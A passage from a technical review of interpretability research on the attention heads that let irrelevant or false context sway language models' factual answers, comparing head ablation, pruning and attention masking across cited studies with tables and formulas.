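Whether the shared mask is worthwhile depends on how often prompts contain a distractor. If a fraction $q$ of prompts contain one, the mask changes average accuracy by $3.8q - 2.3(1-q)$ points, which is positive when $q$ is above 38%. For the relation-specific masks, the threshold is 83%. An instruction-tuned model loses so little accuracy on clean prompts that the shared mask could raise its average accuracy even if distractors were rare.

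### When recovery exceeds 100%

In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) returned to single words and tested Llama-3.1-8B on a wider range of relations. Their 19 relation types fall into four families: associations (a country and its capital), attributes (a banana and its colour), parts and wholes (a wheel and a car) and taxonomy (a sparrow and a bird). Every distractor was a true fact of the same type as the question, as in the example about Japan and China.

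To compare relations on which distractors do different amounts of harm, they divide the effect of an ablation by the size of that harm. If $M$ is the margin of the intact model and $M_S$ the margin after ablating a set of heads $S$, the normalised recovery is

$$R_S = \frac{M_S(\text{distractor}) - M(\text{distractor})}{M(\text{no context}) - M(\text{distractor})} .$$

A value of 0 means the ablation made no difference, and a value of 1 means it restored the whole margin lost to the distractor. Zheng and Shi counted only prompts on which the intact model preferred the right answer without context and the distractor reduced its margin by at least 0.5. Of the 2,280 prompts, 1,722 met both conditions, but fewer than half of the prompts about attributes did.

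Their search ranked all the heads, and they zeroed the top 80, about 8% of the model's total. Zeroing the heads from a search over all relation types together gave an average recovery of 1.464. Heads from searches on single types gave 1.404 on their own type, heads that these searches rarely selected gave only 0.082, and random heads gave a slightly negative recovery.

A recovery of 1.464 means that the ablation more than undid the distractor's effect. With the heads off, the model's margin for the right answer over "Tokyo" was wider than the intact model's margin when the prompt didn't mention Tokyo.

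Niu and colleagues' averages for capital cities show how this can happen. The distractor lowered the margin by 3.07 logits and the ablation raised it by 5.51, so recovery was about 1.8. Of the 2.44 logits by which the gain exceeded the loss, 0.86 is unrelated to the distractor, because the ablation widened the margin by that much even without context. The other 1.58 arises because the distractor helps after the ablation. It still indicates what kind of answer is needed but no longer promotes the capital it names.

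Zheng and Shi's ablation seems to have a similar side effect. They report a "clean harm" of -0.99 for the shared heads and 0.52 for random ones. If this is the margin lost on prompts without a distractor, removing the shared heads widened that margin by about one logit, compared with 4.9 on prompts with a distractor. Recovery therefore poorly measures how much of the distraction passes through these heads.

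Zheng and Shi got a better estimate by replacing the heads' outputs instead of zeroing them. They ran the model on the question alone, saved the shared heads' outputs at the last position, and inserted them at the same position in a run with the distractor. This recovered 60.4% of the lost margin on 100 prompts, compared with 6.5% for the rarely selected heads. The distractor may cause the remaining 40% of the loss through other components, or through the same heads at earlier positions, where the experiment left their outputs unchanged.

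Removing 80 heads may also be more than is needed. Recovery was 0.207 with the top 20 shared heads removed, 0.724 with 40 and 1.464 with 80. If recovery rises linearly between 40 and 80 heads, removing about 55 would undo the average distractor.

### One set of heads or many

Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each relation and concluded that the heads are specific to the relation. If so, a user would need a separate mask for every kind of fact, which would be impractical for a document that mixes many kinds. Zheng and Shi argue that each search finds both heads that are shared across relations and heads that are specific to one.

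Niu and colleagues' own results partly support the idea of shared heads. They switched off the 36 heads found for capital cities while testing the other 14 relations, and the margin widened on all of them. On average, the improvement was about half as large as when they switched off the heads found for the relation being tested. It was 98% as large for the largest city in a country and 24% as large for tools and their tasks. Several relations had many more heads of their own, 110 in one case, so the comparison probably understates how well the 36 heads transfer.

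Zheng and Shi repeated this kind of test across their 19 types. Heads found on one type had an average recovery of 1.40 on that type, 0.96 on other types in the same family, and 0.84 on types from other families. Most of the benefit therefore carries over to unrelated facts, but recovery is higher when the search uses the relation itself. The difference between types in the same family and types from other families is small, and its confidence interval barely excludes zero.

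Zheng and Shi found that the shared set and a set found on a single type had an average of 33 of their 80 heads in common, compared with about 6 expected by chance. They also found that 75 of the 80 shared heads occur in at least one of the single-type sets, but this is weaker evidence of overlap, since 19 random sets of 80 heads would include about 63 of them. The average overlap is 26% of the two sets' combined heads, not far below the 32 to 55% that Niu and colleagues found between repeated searches on the same relation. Part of the apparent specificity may therefore come from randomness in the search.

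On balance, the evidence supports a shared core of heads, with additional heads for each relation. Zheng and Shi removed these groups of heads separately and together, and found that the shared heads added about 2.9 logits to the margin, while the family-specific and type-specific groups added about 1 each. The main results were similar in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

### Why a mixed search may do less damage

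The choice between shared and relation-specific heads also affects clean prompts. Zheng and Shi tested the ablated models without distractors on eight relations from the dataset that Niu and colleagues used. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the right answer was among the top three or top ten tokens.

| Heads removed | Top 3 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.90 | 92.86 |
| Shared set | 84.07 | 92.86 |
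| Family sets, average | 82.17 | 92.89 |
| Single-type sets, average | 78.50 | 91.72 |
| Set for capital cities | 72.25 | 90.87 |

Removing the shared set had almost no effect, whereas removing a single-type set lowered top-three accuracy by 4.4 points on average. Removing the set for capital cities lowered accuracy most visibly on the names of constellations, where top-three accuracy fell from 85.6% to 41.7%. With the shared set removed, it was 87.8%. Removing the shared set did, however, lower accuracy on workplaces from 57.6% to 51.5%.

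Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation fails to distinguish heads that copy the distractor from heads that help to complete ordinary facts. A search on capital cities includes no penalty for removing a head that the model needs for constellations. In a search over mixed relations, removing such a head narrows the margin on the prompts that depend on it, so the objective penalizes the removal. Varied training data thus partly serves the same purpose as the explicit penalty that Liu and Chu added.

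This explanation is plausible but untested. The mixed search also ran for 650 steps, compared with 450 for a single type, so its ranking may be less noisy for that reason alone. A search on one relation with as many steps and different examples as the mixed search would show whether variety matters.

Removing shared heads also did less damage in Liu and Chu's experiments, but their shared masks suppressed much less entrainment than their relation-specific ones. Zheng and Shi's shared set suppressed the distractor as well as their specific sets did. One likely reason for the difference is that Zheng and Shi always removed 80 heads, whereas Liu and Chu selected only heads that appeared in half of their masks.

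Removing the shared heads did, however, somewhat impair learning from examples. Zheng and Shi tested this on 272 prompts with made-up mappings that the model could learn only from the prompt. Top-token accuracy stayed at 31.6%, but the right answer was among the top ten tokens only 61.0% of the time, down from 66.9%. The loss was largest when the labels were invented words, which is also where removing induction heads did the most harm. None of the three studies tested passages that contain the answer, where a head that promotes words from the prompt could help.

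## Heads that weigh a false statement against stored knowledge

A prompt can also make a false claim about the very thing it asks:

```
The capital of Germany is Munich. The capital of Germany is
```

Most models have learned in training that the answer is "Berlin". In a knowledge conflict like this one, the prompt supports one answer (the context answer, "Munich") and the model's weights support another (the stored answer, "Berlin"). According to one influential account, two groups of attention heads in the middle and later layers compete to determine the model's answer. Context heads copy "Munich" from the prompt to the end of the text, and memory heads promote "Berlin". If so, removing context heads should make a model harder to mislead.

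The trade-off is more serious here than with irrelevant text. A model loses little by ignoring a sentence about Japan when the question is about China, but a sentence that addresses the question may correct the model's stored knowledge. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back in 2022, so "The capital of Kazakhstan is Nur-Sultan" was true only between those changes. The sentence alone doesn't show whether it is true. In 2020, a model trained on older text would have needed to copy the new name from its prompt, and a head that does this copies the name whether or not it is correct.

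Without any intervention, models tend to accept false statements in the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gave five models a single passage that contradicted what they had learned. Four of them followed the passage 94 to 100% of the time, with little difference between facts they were more and less certain of. In such models, an ablation could prevent many false answers, but it could also block as many corrections when the passage is right and the model is wrong.

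### Turning one head up or down

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, built 62,992 prompts that each gave a country the wrong capital. They measured how much each head in Pythia-1.4B raised the logit of the true capital relative to the one in the prompt, and picked one memory head, which favored the true capital, and one context head, which favored the one in the prompt. They then scaled a head's value vectors by a factor $\alpha$. Values above 1 strengthened the head, and negative values reversed what it wrote.

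Setting $\alpha$ to -0.7 for the memory head, which goes further than removing it, had the largest effect. It raised context answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut stored answers from 43% to 4%. Getting the model to give the stored answer despite the false statement was much harder. Strengthening the memory head raised stored answers only from 43% to 50%, and weakening the context head did no better. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention may not be enough, because MLPs also help recall facts.

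The memory head's weights mostly favour geographical words, so it seems to specialise in places rather than in truth. Yu and colleagues also used the same heads and factors on CounterFact, a dataset covering many kinds of facts. Both context answers and stored answers became less common, while invalid answers became more common.

### Supporting the truth by suppressing the alternative

A head can make the stored answer more likely without retrieving it. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model rated the false word as more likely than the true one in 96% of cases. Two late heads accounted for about 70% of the total effect against the false word. Both attended to "Google", like the heads that copied it, but they lowered its logit instead of raising that of "Apple". *Copy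 Suppression* had already studied the same two heads.

Ortu and colleagues increased these two GPT-2 heads' attention to the false word fivefold, which raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%. Ablating the two GPT-2 heads cut true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Removing every head that attends to the false statement could therefore remove some of the model's protection against it.

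Ortu and colleagues report only how often the intervention restores the true fact, not how it affects corrections that the model should accept. A user who writes "Redefine", as in their prompts, presumably wants the new answer, so a return to "Apple" could count as a failure.

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main findings in both models but found much less specialisation in Llama-3.1-8B, where one head strongly promoted the false word but several heads shared support for the true one. More than half of the original dataset concerned vehicles or computers and electronics, and the intervention failed on subjects that were rare in it. The false word's logit also dropped markedly when the prompt was phrased as a question instead of repeating the sentence, so part of the effect in GPT-2 comes from continuing a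 repeated phrase rather than accepting a claim.

Dotsinski and colleagues also found that even without the false statement, GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts. On many of the others, the model may have had no stored answer strong enough to outweigh the false statement.

### Scoring heads by path patching

Jin, Cao and colleagues (*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, 2024) removed larger groups of heads and measured the effect in both directions. They tested eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2. For each model, they kept the countries whose capitals it could name correctly and put a false capital in the prompt.

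Jin and colleagues first scored heads by the gradient of the loss, but this score mixes a head's own contribution with those of other heads. They therefore switched to path patching, the method Ye and colleagues used on shifted sums. To find context heads, Jin and colleagues replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt that had a meaningless placeholder instead of "Munich". They kept every other head at its original output, so self-repair by other heads could not hide the head's contribution.

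Let $a_c$ be the context answer, $a_m$ the stored answer, $P$ the probabilities in the original run and $P'$ those in the patched run. The context score is

$$S_c = \mathbb{E}\big[(P(a_c) - P(a_m)) - (P'(a_c) - P'(a_m))\big] .$$

Suppose the patch changes the probability of "Munich" from 0.50 to 0.38 and that of "Berlin" from 0.30 to 0.40. The head's score on this prompt is $0.20 - (-0.02) = 0.22$, so its normal output favours "Munich". A negative score means that the head lowers the probability of the context answer relative to the other answer. For the memory score $S_m$, the two answers swap roles and the placeholder replaces "Germany" instead of "Munich", so the model has no country to look up.

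Jin and colleagues prune heads by zeroing them. They prune the heads with the lowest memory scores to promote stored answers, and those with the lowest context scores to promote context answers. They used 200 examples to choose the share of heads to prune from six values between 1% and 15%, and 5% usually worked well. That is about 22 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 60 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200.

### Both directions at once

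The table shows the percentage of stored and context answers on the capital-city prompts, in that order. The remaining answers were neither.

| Model | Intact | Pruned to favour stored answers | Pruned to favour context answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 40.5 / 59.5 | 95.0 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 97.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2 / 40.8 | 97.9 / 0.6 | 27.5 / 68.9 |
| OPT-2.7B | 40.2 / 59.8 | 93.4 / 0.5 | 1.3 / 97.8 |
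| GPT-J | 37.5 / 62.5 | 93.3 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 99.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 53.3 / 46.6 | 90.2 / 6.7 | 6.7 / 81.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.3 / 53.7 | 98.1 / 1.2 | 1.6 / 97.4 |
| Pythia-12B | 59.7 / 40.3 | 95.0 / 0.6 | 18.6 / 76.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 60.6 / 39.4 | 86.3 / 12.5 | 6.2 / 92.1 |
| Average | 49.7 / 50.3 | 93.7 / 3.0 | 7.8 / 88.8 |

Pruning thus controls which source these models use far better than scaling one head did in Pythia-1.4B. But pruning to favour stored answers made them 44.0 points more common and context answers 47.3 points less common. If a pruned model treats a true correction like a false statement of the same form, it will accept the correction about 3% of the time instead of half. The pruning would then raise overall accuracy only if more than about 52% of the statements that contradict the model's knowledge were false. A user who knows that share could do nearly as well by always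 trusting the more reliable source.

This is an estimate, because every statement in the dataset was false. Real corrections may be more plausible than a randomly assigned capital, so a pruned model might use them more often. The dataset also excludes facts for which a model had no correct stored answer. On those facts, a model that no longer uses the statement would have to guess.

The heads were identified on the capital-city prompts, and pruning them had a weaker effect on other relations. In GPT-J, pruning to favour stored answers raised them from 41.5% to 63.3% for official languages, but only from 54.0% to 58.9% for the countries where cities are located. Suppressing a false answer also does not always bring back the right one. When Llama-2-13B was tested on the continents of countries, pruning cut its context answers from 93.3% to 45.4% but raised its stored answers only from 5.6%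 to 11.9%. The other 43% of its answers were neither. In OPT-1.3B, pruning meant to favour context answers instead lowered them from 80.8% to 44.1% on continents.

### Effects on reading and open questions

Jin and colleagues also tested pruning beyond these simple facts, on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each question came with five retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant. Pruning 3% of the heads to favour the context raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 52.2% in GPT-2 XL, from 54.8% to 58.6% in GPT-J and from 51.4% to 55.4% in OPT-2.7B. The average gain across the three models is 4.8 points. The paper's headline gain of 6.2 points also includes the benefit of an added instruction to rely on the context.

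For these questions, Jin and colleagues report results only for pruning that makes models rely more on helpful context. Pruning that makes models resist context would better test for harm, since it could stop them from using the relevant passage. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may have other functions and that the effect of pruning on a model's original capabilities "remains unexplored".

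One of their experiments suggests that this harm could occur even when the prompt contains a false statement. When they gave GPT-2 XL a true sentence and a false one about a country's capital together, it chose the true capital 97.6% of the time. Tracing the flow of information indicated that the model copied the capital from the true sentence and no longer retrieved it from its weights. Heads that copy from the prompt may therefore protect the model from the false sentence.

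### Answers without any context

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, repeated the pruning on six open models and added a test without context. Their questions covered capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, and the founders and headquarters of companies. Each misleading prompt contained either one false sentence or a paragraph elaborating on the false claim. As before, they chose the heads using only questions about capital cities. The table gives average accuracy in per cent before and after pruning to favour stored answers.

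| Model | No context | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 78.1 → 61.2 | 11.3 → 41.1 | 0.2 → 42.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 82.5 → 80.6 | 25.9 → 82.0 | 0.2 → 54.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.7 → 80.7 | 11.0 → 78.1 | 0.4 → 39.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 77.0 → 76.2 | 29.0 → 78.4 | 1.8 → 62.3 |
| Phi-2 | 62.4 → 62.5 | 31.8 → 34.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 59.8 → 58.5 | 14.1 → 64.5 | 0.0 → 43.2 |

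In four of the six models, pruning raised accuracy after a false sentence by about 50 points or more and lowered accuracy without context by less than 2 points. This is good evidence that a model can keep recalling facts without the heads that let a false sentence override them. The exception was Gemma-2B, whose accuracy without context fell by 17 points, and from 73.0% to 33.3% on book authors. Pruning changed almost nothing in Phi-2.

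The averages without context also reflect how well a model identifies the kind of answer the prompt requires. Without context, StableLM-2 named 6.3% of authors correctly before pruning and 5.1% after, but the pruned model named 70.5% correctly when the prompt included a false sentence. The model had evidently stored this information, and the false sentence indicated that the answer should be a name. Niu and colleagues' distractors helped similarly once the heads that promoted the distracting word were turned off.

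A test without context cannot show whether the pruned model still follows a correction given in the prompt. Li and colleagues did study prompts in which the context is right, but they selected different heads for those prompts, so their results for any one intervention cover either misleading context or correct context, not both.

### Heads that change sides

Li and colleagues argue that a head's effect depends on the prompt, and object to the terms "memory head" and "context head" because they imply a fixed role. In Gemma-2B, they found the heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer after a false sentence, then removed the same heads after a false paragraph. The table shows the change in that probability.

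| Head (layer, number) | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | -0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | -0.13 |

After a false sentence, all four heads act like what Jin and colleagues call memory heads, because removing them makes the model rely more on the prompt. After a false paragraph, two of the four act like context heads instead. Removing heads chosen using short statements could therefore have the opposite of the intended effect on a longer document.

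Ablations that help individually can also interfere with each other. After a false paragraph, Gemma-2B gave the stored answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the head whose ablation helped most raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

Li and colleagues explain this with a small theoretical model that has one head in each of two layers. The first head marks the token that followed an earlier trigger word, as in ordinary induction. The second head does two jobs. It can attend to the marked token and copy it, or attend to the subject and produce the stored fact about it. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the attention scores for the marked token and the subject, and $C_3$ and $C_4$ are the strengths with which the head writes the two answers, the model gives the context answer when

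$$e^{C_1} C_3 > e^{C_2} C_4 .$$

Let $C_1 = 3$, $C_2 = 2$ and $C_3 = C_4 = 1$. The left side is 20.1 and the right side is 7.4, so the second head promotes the copied token. Without the first head, the token has no mark and its attention score drops to about 0. The left side falls to 1, and the second head promotes the stored fact instead. A test of individual heads would label both as context heads, but pruning both would also remove the model's only means of recalling the fact. Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, ordinary training can produce a head that both copies from context and recalls stored facts.

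### How much of the division survives

The evidence that heads change roles in real models is narrower than the objection may suggest. The table of four heads covers only one kind of fact in one small model, Gemma-2B, which pruning also damaged most. If most heads switched unpredictably between favouring the context and favouring stored knowledge, removing heads identified on capital cities would probably not have restored so many answers about companies and books in Llama-2-7B or OLMo-7B. Still, pruning worked less well against false paragraphs in every model except Gemma-2B, which is consistent with some heads playing a different role on those prompts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) concludes from the same findings that intervening on a single head may not robustly steer a model towards either source.

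Li and colleagues' own method also uses helpful heads but selects them more strictly. A head qualifies only if changing its strength helps, or at least does no harm, on prompts with no context, prompts with a false sentence and prompts with a false paragraph. The model then runs twice, first to save the selected heads' outputs and then to add scaled copies of them, with a positive scale for some heads and a negative one for others. Because the saved outputs come from an unmodified run, changing one head does not alter the correction applied to the next.

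With this method, Llama-3-8B scored 84.5% without context, 84.2% after a false sentence and 84.7% after a false paragraph. A version with the same selection but only one run scored 80.2%, 77.4% and 73.7%, so both the selection and the second run seem to matter. Because false text barely changed the two-run model's accuracy, the method probably makes the model almost as unresponsive to a true paragraph that contradicts its stored knowledge. Li and colleagues accept that neither the context nor stored knowledge is always right, and leave the choice to the user.

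Newer work supports a partial division between recalling facts and reading them from the context. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scored heads by how much they contribute to answers that a model has to find in its context. Ablating the top heads severely impaired this ability but left accuracy near its original level on questions that need no context, such as which country Paris belongs to. Those questions are about well-known facts, and accuracy on rarer facts might fall more. Even if the division were perfect, removing the retrieval heads would make the model resist true corrections in the prompt as much as false claims. It would be hard to convince the model that Munich is the capital of Germany, but also that Kazakhstan had renamed its capital.

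## Blocking a head's view of the context instead of removing the head

Zeroing a head removes its entire output, including what it takes from the question. Attention masking is more selective, because it leaves the head in place and only stops it from attending to certain positions, such as those of a retrieved passage. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) masked about ten heads per model this way. They chose heads that let irrelevant text interfere with the answer, and tried to avoid those that the model needs for helpful text.

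### How irrelevant text weakens the right answer

Kukreja and colleagues put different sentences before the question "The capital of Germany is" and measured how each one changed the logit of "Berlin".

| Sentence before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | -0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | -1.1 |
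| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | -2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | -2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers did almost as much harm as the false claim about the capital. Contextual entrainment doesn't explain this, because raising the logit of "Computers" does not by itself lower the logit of "Berlin". The average effect over a set of factual questions was smaller. A short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit by 0.4 to 1.5 in four of five models and raised it by 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. A paragraph of about 100 tokens lowered it by 0.5 to 1.9 in all five.

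To find the heads involved, Kukreja and colleagues ran each question with and without irrelevant text. They then gave every head $h$ an intrusion score, which is an average over all these pairs of runs:

$$\text{intrusion}(h) = \operatorname{mean}\big[\, a_h \cdot \max(0,\; D_h^{\text{bare}} - D_h^{\text{irr}}) \,\big] .$$

Here $a_h$ is head $h$'s total attention from the last position to the irrelevant text, and $D_h$ is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit. If a head puts 0.4 of its attention on the sentence about computers, and its contribution to "Berlin" falls from 0.5 to 0.2, it scores $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$ on this prompt. A head whose contribution rises scores zero.

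The intrusion score and the vulnerability score of Jiao and colleagues both multiply attention by a change in output, but the vulnerability score counts any change, while the intrusion score counts only a loss of support for the right answer. A high intrusion score means that attention to the irrelevant text and the loss occurred together, but it doesn't prove that reading the text caused the loss.

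The highest-scoring heads, or intrusion heads, differ from the entrainment heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top twenty was among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities. Heads chosen only because they copy were also poor targets. Masking eight of them lowered the right answer's logit with helpful context by 0.03 to 0.13 in four of the five models. In those four, it changed the logit with irrelevant context by at most about 0.01.

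### What the heads stop contributing

A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads, so it splits exactly into two parts:

$$o_h = P_h + U_h ,$$

where $P_h$ comes from the irrelevant text and $U_h$ from everything else, mainly the question. The table shows how a short irrelevant sentence changed the support that twenty intrusion heads gave to the right answer and to words from the sentence (the distractor), and how much of each change came from $P$.

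| Model | Right answer, total | Right answer, from $P$ | Distractor, total | Distractor, from $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | -0.06 | 0.00 | +0.29 | +0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | -0.07 | -0.01 | +0.28 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | -0.25 | +0.07 | +2.32 | +2.19 |
| Pythia-6.9B | -0.66 | 0.00 | +2.21 | +1.51 |
| GPT-2 XL | -2.95 | -0.04 | +7.08 | +5.22 |

The information the heads read from the sentence promotes the words in that sentence but hardly suppresses "Berlin". Nearly all of the lost support for "Berlin" comes from a weaker $U$. The question still contributes to the right answer, though less than before, and zeroing the head would remove that contribution too.

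These figures measure how far the heads' outputs point towards a word, and they don't translate directly into final logits. In GPT-2 XL, the heads' support fell by 2.95, but the right answer's logit fell by only 0.38. In Llama and Mistral, the heads' support fell very little.

Much of the loss may also have little to do with the irrelevant text's topic. When Kukreja and colleagues compared this text with neutral filler of the same length, the heads still promoted the distractor, but much of the difference in support for the right answer disappeared. Any extra text of that length seems to weaken $U$ to some extent.

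### How the mask changes the output

Suppose a head gives the irrelevant text a total attention weight of $a$. The mask sets the scores of those positions to minus infinity before the model turns scores into weights, which makes their weights zero. The other weights keep their proportions but must now add up to one instead of $1-a$, so each is divided by $1-a$. The head then writes $U_h/(1-a)$, and the change in its output is

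$$\frac{U_h}{1-a} - (P_h + U_h) = -P_h + \frac{a}{1-a}\, U_h .$$

With $a = 0.4$, the mask stops the head from writing $P_h$ and multiplies $U_h$ by $1/0.6$, or about 1.67. Suppose $P_h$ adds 0.5 to the logit of "Computers" and $U_h$ adds 0.3 to the logit of "Berlin". Zeroing the head removes both contributions, while the mask removes only the one to "Computers" and raises the one to "Berlin" from 0.3 to 0.5.

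The formula assumes that the head's inputs stay the same, but they change if the mask also covers heads in earlier layers. The amplification is usually smaller than in this example, because the twenty heads gave a short irrelevant sentence an average of 9 to 25% of their attention, depending on the model. At those averages, $U$ grows by a factor of 1.10 to 1.33.

Unlike zero or mean ablation, the mask cannot change the model's output on a clean prompt without context, because there is nothing to block.

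Kukreja and colleagues also applied the two parts of the change separately. Removing $P$ accounted for most of the drop in the distractor's logit, while amplifying $U$ increased the heads' direct support for the right answer. On prompts with a long irrelevant paragraph, applying both parts raised the right answer's probability, relative to its starting value, by about 32% in GPT-2 XL, 7% in Pythia-6.9B and 2% in Mistral-7B. It lowered that probability by about 2% in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, though the change in Qwen was within the margin of error.

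### Intrusion heads and retrieval heads

Retrieval heads find relevant information in a long context and carry it into the answer. The standard test for them hides a short answer in a large amount of unrelated text. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) explains that a head counts as copying a token if, while the model generates that token, the head attends most strongly to the same token in the hidden answer. The head's retrieval score is the share of the answer it copies, so a head that copies three of an answer's five tokens scores 0.6. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024), masking the top-scoring heads consistently lowered long-context performance more than masking the same number of random heads.

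Kukreja and colleagues used a related score, which combines a head's attention to the answer in a helpful sentence with how strongly its output promotes that answer. In each model, 3 to 6 heads ranked in the top twenty by both this score and the intrusion score. Kukreja and colleagues describe the two groups as largely distinct, which is fair, but chance alone would produce an overlap of less than one head, so some heads evidently serve both purposes.

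To compare the groups, they excluded the heads the groups shared and masked the 14 to 17 that remained in each. The table shows how much this changed the right answer's logit.

| Model | Intrusion heads, helpful context | Intrusion heads, short irrelevant | Intrusion heads, long irrelevant | Retrieval heads, helpful context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | -0.06 | +0.05 | +0.07 | -0.49 |
| Mistral-7B | -0.08 | 0.00 | +0.05 | -0.28 |
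| Qwen2.5-7B | -0.23 | -0.11 | -0.03 | -0.37 |
| Pythia-6.9B | -0.11 | +0.16 | +0.09 | -0.07 |
| GPT-2 XL | -0.03 | +0.15 | +0.37 | -0.30 |

In four of the five models (all but Pythia-6.9B), masking the retrieval heads did more damage with helpful context, which supports the distinction. But the gains with irrelevant context clearly exceed the losses with helpful context only in GPT-2 XL. In Llama the two are about equal, and Qwen does worse on every kind of prompt.

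Excluding retrieval heads from the mask more strictly reduces the harm when the context is helpful. When Kukreja and colleagues excluded the top forty retrieval heads and then masked twenty intrusion heads, the right answer's probability with helpful context fell by 1 to 2%, compared with 7 to 17% when they masked the retrieval heads. For masks of ten heads, they report results with helpful context only for Llama-3.1-8B, where the right answer's logit rose by 0.010 in the base model and 0.039 in the instruction-tuned version.

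However, masking the same ten heads helped little on those questions. In the base model, it raised the logit by 0.009 with a short irrelevant sentence and by 0.015 with a long paragraph, less than 1% of the drop the irrelevant text had caused.

Sparing retrieval heads also protects only the kind of retrieval that the score measures. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* notes that a score based on strict copying can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, such as when the model paraphrases a passage or reasons over it. Kukreja and colleagues likewise score heads using answers that appear word for word in the context.

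### Accuracy on four tasks

The mask did much better on harder tasks. Kukreja and colleagues chose ten heads per model using simple factual questions, then used the same heads on four other tasks. GSM-IC adds an irrelevant sentence to a school maths problem, and GSM-DC adds irrelevant arithmetic steps. HotpotQA adds unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs to the passages needed for the answer, and PubMedQA adds unrelated medical abstracts. The added text lowered accuracy, and the table gives each intervention's recovery, which is the percentage of that loss it restored.

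| Task | Ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked | Final position's state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3 | 28.8 | 96.7 |
| GSM-IC | 58.5 | 27.8 | 108.8 |
| HotpotQA | 48.5 | 29.5 | 85.5 |
| PubMedQA | 63.3 | 35.9 | 99.3 |
| Average | 56.9 | 30.5 | 97.6 |

When Kukreja and colleagues repeated the search separately on each task, at least nine of the ten heads were the same every time. Instruction tuning changes the set more than switching tasks does, since the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B share only about six of their ten heads.

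The ten heads exclude retrieval heads, while the twenty are those with the highest intrusion scores, including some that also retrieve. Kukreja and colleagues interpret the lower recovery with twenty heads as a sign that the additional heads are useful. That is plausible, but masking more heads could also explain the lower recovery. Masking twenty heads that include no retrieval heads would distinguish these explanations.

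The GSM-IC average comes from only two models, and the appendix gives a recovery of 45.3% for PubMedQA instead of 63.3%, which would lower the overall average to about 52%. The averages also exclude the four conditions in which the added text did no harm, which are the ones that show whether the mask itself lowers accuracy. With the mask, accuracy was unchanged in two of these conditions, but it fell from 74% to 69% for Qwen2.5-7B with two extra HotpotQA paragraphs and from 66% to 57% for Pythia-6.9B with one extra PubMedQA abstract.

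On HotpotQA, the benefit of masking ten heads depended heavily on how much text was added. The figures are percentage accuracy before and after masking.

| Model | No added paragraphs, unmasked | 4 added | 6 added | 8 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68 | 44 → 44 | 22 → 56 | 18 → 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 72 | 40 → 42 | 30 → 59 | 24 → 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 50 → 46 | 26 → 48 | 22 → 52 |
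| Pythia-6.9B | 42 | 32 → 36 | 22 → 40 | 18 → 38 |

The mask produced large gains in every model with six or eight added paragraphs, but made almost no difference with four. All four masked models also did better with six irrelevant paragraphs than with four, which the proposed mechanism does not predict.

Sampling may be part of the reason. On HotpotQA and PubMedQA, every accuracy without a mask is an even percentage, as it would be with 50 questions. Several accuracies with the mask are odd, which 50 questions cannot produce, so Kukreja and colleagues may have tested the masked models on a different set. With 50 questions, the standard error is about 7 points. The gains of 20 to 34 points with eight added paragraphs are too large and consistent to be noise, but the losses of 5 and 9 points could be. These four tasks also have no random-head control.

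### Replacing whole states

Larger repairs recover more, but they require a second run of the model without the irrelevant text. In one experiment, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the last-position outputs of all attention heads in the middle third of the layers with the same heads' outputs for the bare question. This restored 41 to 90% of the lost logit in four of the models. Qwen2.5-7B had no loss to restore with short irrelevant text and showed no clear recovery with long text.

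The same replacement removed 45 to 87% of the benefit of helpful context in those four models, and 33% in Qwen. The replacement outputs contain nothing from the context, so useful information is lost along with the useless. Blocking the same heads from attending to the context raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17, which suggests that most of the interference reaches these heads indirectly, through states the context has already changed.

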